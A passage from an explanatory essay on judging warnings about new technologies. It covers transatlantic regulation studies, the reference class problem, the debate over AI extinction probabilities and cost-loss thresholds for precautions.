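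The researchers could not find a complete list of risks, so they made one. They started with well-known studies of how people perceive risk, followed up the references, and searched libraries and the web until they had 403 lists from 252 sources, with 11,992 entries. They dropped entries about other parts of the world and some that seemed too vague or unsuited to regulation, such as "friend does not appreciate a gift". Then they merged entries that described the same risk, so "policework" and "being a policeman" became "police work", while nuclear waste stayed separate from nuclear power. That left 2,878 risks.

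One full-time researcher and six part-time assistants took about a year to compile the list. Two more people spent another year sorting the risks into categories and scoring the 100 that the team had sampled.

Few of the 100 risks in the sample would have appeared in a book of famous controversies. Fabry and Garbasso (2014) print the full list in *The Reality of Precaution*. The list includes sea level rise and air pollution, but also sake, snowboarding, jogging and circuses.

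For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, two members of the team separately gave a score of +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or they could not tell. They also rated how confident they were. Their scores differed by about 0.1 on average. One reason was that, when they knew the American rules well but had little information about the European ones, one member recorded a tie while the other scored the United States as stricter. They settled their differences by discussion, but a written rule for such cases could have prevented this disagreement.

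The average score over all risks and years was 0.04 after adjusting for the scorers' confidence and −0.02 without the adjustment. Neither differs significantly from zero. European rules became slightly stricter relative to American ones after 1990, but by no more than if three to six of the 100 risks had changed sides. Only five risks followed the pattern Vogel had described. For 33, neither side was ever stricter, but for 12 of those the team found no information about regulation.

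The case studies had mostly been accurate. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) compares Vogel's book with a collection of case studies that Wiener and colleagues had helped to produce. When both books covered the same subject, such as hormones in beef or genetically modified food, they generally reached the same verdict, except on mad cow disease. The books differed on the overall trend because they covered different cases. Wiener and colleagues compare scholars who study different cases to the blind men in the parable who each touch a different part of an elephant.

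Vogel replied that he was interested only in important risks caused by business, and suspected that the sample would show a larger shift if it gave important risks more weight. Wiener and colleagues answered that businesses had directly or indirectly caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, and that only five of those, or 6 percent, fitted Vogel's pattern. They added that tobacco and fine particles in the air were arguably the most important risks in either book, and that American rules on both had been stricter since 1990. This answers Vogel only in part, because the sorting of business risks was preliminary and tobacco and fine particles are again hand-picked examples.

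Hammitt and colleagues measured how strict the rules were, not whether the fears behind them were true. A strict rule about a harmless substance counted as much as a strict rule about a deadly one, so their results don't show what share of warnings were true. They also scored the rules as announced, without checking whether anyone enforced them.

Their list would need more work before anyone could use it to count true warnings. An entry such as "jogging" becomes a warning only when somebody finds a dated claim that jogging causes a particular harm. The sources were in English and mostly academic, and there were over four times as many entries for the United States as for Europe. A source list from 1995 might include a chemical because scientists had already proved it dangerous, which would bring back selection on the outcome. Researchers would have to use only lists older than the decisive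 evidence to avoid this.

### One warning in several classes

If a full count showed that 30 percent of warnings about new technologies had come true, anyone hearing a new warning would still have to decide whether that figure applied to it.

*The reference class problem is your problem too*, by the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), describes the general difficulty. The same event can belong to several classes, and its probability can change with the class used. A smoker who runs marathons belongs to the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, which have different death rates.

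Many philosophers had thought this was a problem only for theories that define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the main rival theories, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. He solves part of the problem by arguing that a probability is always relative to some condition. The runner has one probability of dying this year given that he smokes and another given that he runs marathons, and the two do not contradict each other. Hájek concedes that the runner still does not know which figure to rely on.

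Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has warned that AI could kill everyone. That is a warning about a new technology, a warning from one of its developers, and a prediction of human extinction. A full count might produce figures like these invented ones.

| Reference class | Warnings | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about new technologies | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Warnings from a technology's own developers | 20 | 12 | 60% |
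| Predictions of human extinction | 50 | 0 | 0% |

People on both sides could quote the count correctly. Someone who shares Hubinger's fear could cite the 60 percent, arguing that developers know their own products best. A sceptic could cite the zero, although anyone alive to do the count would always find zero there.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. The narrowest class here is predictions of extinction from the technology's own developers, and it may not contain any earlier cases. We cannot work out its rate from the rates for wider classes. If ten of the 20 warnings from developers were about new technologies, anywhere from two to ten of those ten could be true.

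*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when people make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An agency that assesses thousands of chemicals can check which way of classifying them has given the most accurate predictions, but nobody can do that for human extinction.

### Whether AI extinction has a suitable class

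In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that the difficulty of choosing one is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for setting a premium. Political events are harder to classify, and they consider extinction by AI harder still.

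They reject the classes others have proposed, including extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. They argue that none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. AI's own record does not help much either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this figure would describe current systems, not the future ones people fear.

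Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters can only guess without a reference class or a well-tested theory. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among "superforecasters", people with expertise in forecasting, was 0.38 percent.

A forecaster's record on other questions cannot show who is right, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. With squared-error scoring, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would get the better score. Even a scoring rule more sensitive to small probabilities would require about a hundred million.

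Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that a single probability suits AI badly, but he would replace it with other numbers. He imagines a six-sided die on which one side has a star, two are blank and nobody has seen the other three. Lohn's Belief in a star is 1/6, the share of sides known to have one, and its Plausibility is 4/6, the share not known to be blank. Someone who went only by the three visible sides would estimate the chance of a star at 1/3, which would hide that half the die is unknown.

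In the same way, an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent may have a lot of evidence or almost none. Asking for both of Lohn's figures would show which. But for AI, the two figures could be so far apart that a government would learn little more than how uncertain everyone is.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no past frequency can give a probability of extinction by AI. But if AI differs from other cases only in degree, some past cases may still be relevant to parts of the question. Extinction by AI would require several steps, and some of these have their own reference classes. Researchers could count, for example, how often companies have failed to contain a system they were testing.

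People can also usefully forecast events that have no obvious base rate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while newspapers and magazines were still publishing confident predictions that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, since people remember the forecast because it came true.

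A reader of the essay raised a different objection: if the risk is so hard to estimate, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely? They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low. A government that leaves AI alone is also relying on a judgment about the risk, if only that it is too small or too uncertain to justify acting.

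### How probable a harm must be before it pays to act

In a comment on Marcus's blog, a researcher he had quoted there suggested starting with the decision. Because the probability of doom matters only in relation to specific choices, people should first work out how high it would have to be to change them.

Meteorologists have a simple method for this, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to a paper by Ångström in 1922. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss if the harm occurs without it, and p the probability of the harm. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who does not will lose pL on average. If the precaution removes the risk completely, it is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

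p > C/L

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the possible loss. It is worth taking whenever the probability of harm is above 10 percent, even though at 11 percent it will turn out unnecessary about eight times out of nine.

Suppose 10 of 100 warnings are true. Each real harm costs 100 million dollars if nobody prevents it, and each precaution costs 1 million.

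| Policy | Cost of precautions | Loss from harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 0 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Act on every warning | $100 million | 0 | $100 million |
| Act only on the 10 true warnings | $10 million | 0 | $10 million |

The threshold is 1 percent and 10 percent of the warnings are true, so acting on all 100 is far better than ignoring them, although 90 of the precautions will be needless. Knowing that the share of true warnings is low or high is therefore not enough to decide whether to act. If 60 percent of warnings were true but each precaution cost 80 million dollars, the threshold would be 80 percent, and accepting the losses would be cheaper.

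Someone who knows only the base rate has to treat all warnings alike, either acting on every one or ignoring every one. Palmer and Richardson measure the value of a forecasting system by how far it improves on this, with perfect knowledge as the upper limit. In the example, perfect knowledge would save a further 90 million dollars. An agency that examined the evidence for each warning, and acted on all 10 true ones and 30 of the false ones, would spend 40 million dollars and achieve two-thirds of that saving.

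Real precautions rarely remove a risk completely. If a precaution prevents only a quarter of the expected loss, the threshold is four times as high, or 4 percent in this example. C should also include the lost benefits of any banned product. The people who pay for a precaution may not be the ones it protects, and the formula doesn't account for this.

### Choosing the size of the loss

Using the formula requires a value for L, which Palmer and Richardson point out can include both money and human suffering. An advocate who chooses L freely can make the threshold as low as they like, so selective examples can distort the estimated size of a loss as well as the apparent share of warnings that come true.

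Suppose that nine of the 10 true warnings concerned harms of 5 million dollars each and the tenth concerned a disaster that cost 955 million. The average is still 100 million. A campaigner who cites the disaster as the typical loss will get a threshold of about 0.1 percent, while an opponent who cites one of the others will get 20 percent. Opponents of precaution can also inflate C, for instance by treating the expensive swine flu programme of 1976 as a typical needless measure.

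For a policy that covers all 100 warnings, the average loss is the right figure. A full count should therefore record whether the warning was true, the loss, and the cost of precautions for every sampled case. Even then, the average might be unreliable because nearly all of it comes from a single disaster. A random sample of 50 of the 100 warnings would have a 50 percent chance of missing that disaster. If it did, the estimated average loss would be 5 million.

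Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past losses to average. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people consider extinction an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, C/L is close to zero, so almost any probability of extinction justifies almost any precaution. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they might give up on earth. They add that even a 1 percent risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, but they think it would be very unwise to take such measures based on a guess.

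But an enormous L does not always favour the precaution, because the precaution may carry a risk of extinction too. If p is the probability of extinction without a restriction on AI and q is the probability with it, the restriction is worth its cost when

(p − q)L > C

When L is very large, the case for a restriction depends almost entirely on whether p is greater than q. People who want to restrict AI development think it is. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the risk, which would make q greater than p. If they are right, a larger L strengthens the case against the restriction.
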